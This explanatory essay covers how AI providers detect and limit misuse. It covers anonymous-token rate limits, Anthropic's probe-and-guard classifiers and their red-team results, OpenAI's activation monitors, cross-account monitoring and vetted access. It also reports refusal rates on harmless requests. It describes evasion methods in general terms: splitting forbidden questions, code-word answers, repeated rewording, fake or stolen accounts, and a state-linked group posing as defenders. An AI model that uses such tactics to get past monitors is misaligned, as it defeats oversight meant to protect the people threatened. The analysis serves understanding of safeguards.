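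Google might still learn about misuse in general, because its technical brief describes a way to collect statistics in which staff see only anonymous totals. If Google counted blocked replies this way, a sudden rise might reveal that a new way of evading the filter was spreading, without showing who was using it. However, the brief doesn't mention using these statistics for the AI Safety Modules, and a count of blocked replies would miss the attempts that succeeded.

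These losses come with a benefit to users. A dishonest employee can't browse people's medical questions, and a court can't obtain conversations that the company doesn't have. OpenAI, which stores its users' chats, had to produce 20 million of them in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

Google may soon add a persistent memory to its private cloud, which it announced in September 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for assistants to carry on across a person's devices. A filter with access to that memory could in principle detect repeated attempts without staff seeing them. But people would have to accept that a memory meant to help them was also being used to check on them.

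### What limits on tokens can do

The provider can still count requests. Apple's tokens work similarly to Privacy Pass, a standard from the standards body IETF for authorising people without learning who they are. The service that issues single-use tokens can limit how many a device gets, or refuse a particular long-lived token.

Dittmar and colleagues measured Apple's limits between December 2025 and March 2026. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit could disable the token for one to two months, and they triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests a day. Changing the software on their own machines didn't lift these limits, and a shortage of tokens restricted which tests they could run. Apple may have changed the numbers since then, especially as iOS 27 introduced daily limits for each user of outside apps.

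Like AICore's quotas, these limits hinder a spammer, or a company trying to resell free access, much more than someone who needs one reply. If each rewording independently had a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, and more than 99.9% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests will never work and a person learns from each failure. But a limit that stopped the man after 10 attempts would also stop many people editing an ordinary letter.

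A provider could in principle count only blocked requests, which would exclude people making harmless ones, such as asking for help with a letter. But the servers that read the prompts would then have to report something about those prompts.

Apple's tokens may already carry a little more information than a count. When Apple issues a token, its fraud checks add eight bits, and the company hasn't disclosed what those bits represent. Eight bits can distinguish 256 groups, which is far too few to identify one person among hundreds of millions but would be enough for a rough score of how suspicious a device looks.

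### Detecting abuse without exposing conversations

The most cautious proposal is to keep the whole check inside the protected servers, as Google does. In its private cloud for WhatsApp, Meta has a similar guard that checks its AI's summaries of people's messages. The guard can block a bad summary without notifying anyone, but the person who requested it can immediately try again.

A stronger version would penalise a token instead of a named user. If a filter in the cloud repeatedly caught forbidden requests from one long-lived token, it could report only the token, and the issuing service would stop accepting it. Nobody at the company would read the prompts or learn who wrote them. Apple includes the long-lived token in each request partly to allow some action against abuse in future, though it told developers and researchers that it doesn't yet use the token this way.

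Such a ban would last only until the device obtained a new token. Dittmar and colleagues found that one device could get several tokens in a row before a limit applied, and that Apple's servers weren't checking the signature on the long-lived token. Apple would have to fix both problems before token bans could work against someone who controls the device. The servers would also need to store some information about each token between requests, which Apple's rule against keeping user data might not allow.

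In 2025, OpenAI described a long-term plan that goes further. It would encrypt ChatGPT conversations so that even OpenAI couldn't normally read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems and might pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small group of vetted human reviewers. This would restore human judgement in those cases and could help the woman the man is threatening.

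Critics object that any such channel weakens the promise of privacy for everyone, because the company could later expand what it reports. Mandatory nudity filters raise the same worry, but this system would report its findings from the start.

False alarms would also expose innocent people. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 10 contain a serious threat. A classifier that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would send reviewers 9 real threats and about 1,000 harmless conversations. Many of these would probably be about violence, illness or despair, which people have particular reason to keep private.

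Supporters can reply that attestation makes this channel easier to supervise than a promise in a privacy policy would. The provider could put the reporting rules in the publicly logged software, so that it couldn't change them secretly. The protected servers could also publish a signed count of the conversations they send to reviewers, so outsiders would see if it jumped from 10 a day to 10,000.

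This protects well against secret expansion of the rules but less well against open expansion, since a company or a government may widen them publicly. It also works better for simple rules than for a trained classifier, which outsiders would struggle to check. Token bans expose much less, since no one reads the conversation. But a wrongly banned novelist would find it hard to appeal, because the server would have deleted the scene that could prove the mistake.

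## Cloud services that know the account holder

Most hosted AI services don't offer the anonymity that Apple and Google built into their private clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic normally run their models on servers that can read each request and link it to an account. The companies can therefore consider a customer's earlier requests and stop serving that customer.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

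Anthropic runs guard models beside Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", written rules for what Claude may and may not help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate many artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). When a new danger appears, it can change the rules and generate new examples.

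The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

Each classifier examined only one side of the conversation, so attackers could evade them by scattering a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text, or by having Claude answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. Such tricks also make the answers worse. On a test of advanced science, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%.

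Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the newest published design, which has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that uses Claude's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally while it writes. For each token, the probe computes

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights that set how much each activation counts, and *b* is a constant. A high score suggests harmful content. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the prompt and reply together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard model's. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the guard model, which keeps compute use low.

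Anthropic paid testers to attack this design and three others. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
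| One guard model for both | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the newest design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. It measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate includes any attacks the system caught, so the rate of false refusals is presumably a little lower. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the old design refused only 0.073% in the newer tests. The new architecture therefore probably explains little of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%.

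The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest design and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two guard models, using automated tools and considerable effort. It is unclear whether the newest design would have withstood those jailbreaks.

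Most of this system could run on a user's computer. The probe would suit a phone especially well because it uses activations the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. But an owner who controlled the software could ignore the score, or privately test different wordings until the score stayed low.

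### After the classifier flags a request

Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of models for general use. When its safeguards flag a request about biology or hacking, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August server-side update that reduced these switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own tests.

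OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations in higher-risk uses. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the service pauses the answer midway while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for content about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It passes any matches to a slower guard model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which compares the reply with OpenAI's list of dangerous assistance.

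SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

These specialised guards don't cover the man who wants to threaten his former partner, so he would need to get past the model's trained refusals. OpenAI tested these refusals separately, using prompts that other AI models had written to defeat its earlier models. Astra resisted 98.3% of the attacks involving severe violence, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

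### Looking across conversations

A request that mentions only when the woman leaves for work may look harmless by itself. OpenAI's safety context, a safeguard against violence and self-harm, combines warning signs from several conversations. If the man had described his anger the day before, the service might treat the new request differently.

Some attacks show up only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. To find such patterns, since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, including for most business customers that were previously exempt. Its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation,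 and a log they can't alter records each access.

A careful attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers gave Claude small tasks and told it they were doing defensive security work. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. Reviewing many requests together can thus uncover an operation that individual checks missed, though in this case Anthropic uncovered it only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

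Anthropic's 2026 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved stolen customer credentials. It gives no totals, so it supports the claim that misuse happens but doesn't show how much of it monitoring catches.

A program on a laptop could keep its own history and check it for repeated attempts, but the laptop's owner could erase that history. The laptop also has no records of other accounts' activity. Detecting one operation spread over 20 accounts requires one party to hold data from all 20.

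### Suspension and milder penalties

When an OpenAI account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes a person, may examine it more closely. OpenAI can then monitor the account more, block more of its requests, cut off advanced biology or hacking help, or suspend it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the service identifies a user as higher risk, so the same question can get different answers on different accounts.

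Many people use these models through another company's app, which sends all its users' requests under one business account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier for the user to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. But if OpenAI suspends a novelist by mistake, the novelist may be able to point to the scene in the logs, which a private cloud would have deleted.

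Suspension works in the cloud because the customer needs the provider's server for every answer. Software on a user's device could also lock itself after repeated violations, but the owner could reinstall it or restore an earlier copy, and the provider couldn't stop a copy that never went online.

### Identity checks and wider access

Providers can also relax their filters for customers whose identity they know. Anthropic (2026) released its strongest model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Version 5.1 kept this arrangement. Fable 5.1 can look for security flaws, but its safeguards redirect requests to write programs that exploit them. Vetted security specialists and life scientists can apply for wider access through separate programmes. Life scientists given this access get looser biology safeguards, but all other safeguards stay in place.

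OpenAI has similar programmes. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. For security work, members must also turn on stronger account protection, which makes sense because a stolen account would give the thief the same privileges.

Vetting makes a large difference to what users can do. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a working demonstration of an exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Without vetted access, OpenAI would have to either deny defenders this help or offer it to everyone.

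A device could store a signed permit showing that its owner had passed an identity check, and a local model could require the permit before answering sensitive questions. An owner with root access might be able to remove that requirement. The provider also couldn't revoke the permit on a computer that stayed offline, or notice that a vetted biologist had lent the computer to someone else.

### One app with three routes

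Since 2026, a single app has been able to combine services that identify the account holder with ones that don't. Through Apple's framework, it can use the on-device model, Private Cloud Compute or an outside model such as Claude or Gemini. Apple describes these options but doesn't say whose rules apply to each, so the entries marked "probably" below are inferences.

| Route | Filters | Usage policy | Who holds the account |
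|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | Apple's guardrails, on the device | Apple's rules for developers and users | The model needs none, though the app may have its own |
| Private Cloud Compute | Probably Apple's guardrails, at a point Apple hasn't disclosed | Probably the same Apple rules | The developer holds Apple's permission; the user's device has anonymous tokens |
| Claude or Gemini | Probably Anthropic's or Google's, plus any the developer adds | Probably Anthropic's or Google's, plus the developer's | Probably the developer, who pays for the model |

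Suppose the man types his threat into a writing app that uses all three. A filter may block him on either of Apple's own routes, but Apple can't see that he is rewording a threat.

If the app sends the request to Claude, Anthropic can read it and, depending on the model and the contract, may keep it for 30 days. But the account is probably the developer's, so Anthropic may know which app sent the threat but not who wrote it. It could ask the developer to identify him. If it suspended the developer's account instead, Claude would stop working for every user of the app. An app could ask users to connect their own Anthropic accounts, which would give Anthropic a direct relationship with the man.

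He may get three chances this way, one from each route, and neither Apple nor Anthropic would know about all three. Only the app's developer could link them, and only if the app kept a record.

### Customers who keep their own records

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an AI company store their data. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days by default, but approved business customers can have their prompts and replies left out of these records. In exchange, those customers must ensure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can still check each request as it arrives, but it has no stored text to search for patterns.

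OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal. Axios contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule, and Anthropic later announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

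Anthropic's version also keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage and sends its warnings to the customer for review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the warnings.

Both systems store the evidence of misuse where someone other than the provider controls it, which would be useless on the man's own laptop. This is more reasonable for a bank, which wants to catch the likely offender, an employee or a thief with a stolen password. The approach is weaker when the customer itself is the abuser. OpenAI would still receive its short signal and could act on it, but Anthropic's announcement does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a warning about itself.

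OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It could then keep and read that customer's flagged requests. Even with the exemption in place, it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse.

### New accounts and stolen ones

A suspended user can open another account. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each rewording has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, and that the provider suspends an account after ten blocked attempts. Each account then has about a 10% chance of success, so an attacker needs about ten accounts on average. Opening ten accounts is easy if each needs only an email address, but much harder if each needs a different person's identity document.

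Well-organised attackers can manage far more than ten accounts. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake ones. They train their own models on the answers they collect, a practice called distillation. An attacker who instead steals a real company's credentials inherits the account's good record and perhaps its wider access.

Jailbreaks also remain a problem for cloud services. Before Astra's release, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside firms then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

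### What the companies say about keeping models on servers

Anthropic and OpenAI both make access to their models depend on these controls. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". OpenAI gave a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and planned to give other defenders access later. Both examples concern who may use a model on the company's servers. Neither company appears to have said that it keeps its strongest models off users' devices because the controls wouldn't work there.

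That is still a reasonable inference. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so if Anthropic let people download Fable, they could run it without its classifiers and the two would become the same product. Anthropic comes closest to this argument in warning that abilities copied through distillation can reach the public "without adequate safeguards". OpenAI did let people download gpt-oss, but only after the worst-case test described earlier.

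Safety is unlikely to be the only reason companies keep their strongest models in the cloud. Anthropic charges for Fable by the token, and it would struggle to do that if customers had their own copies. The strongest models are also probably too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop, so companies haven't yet had to decide whether to let most people run them on their own devices.
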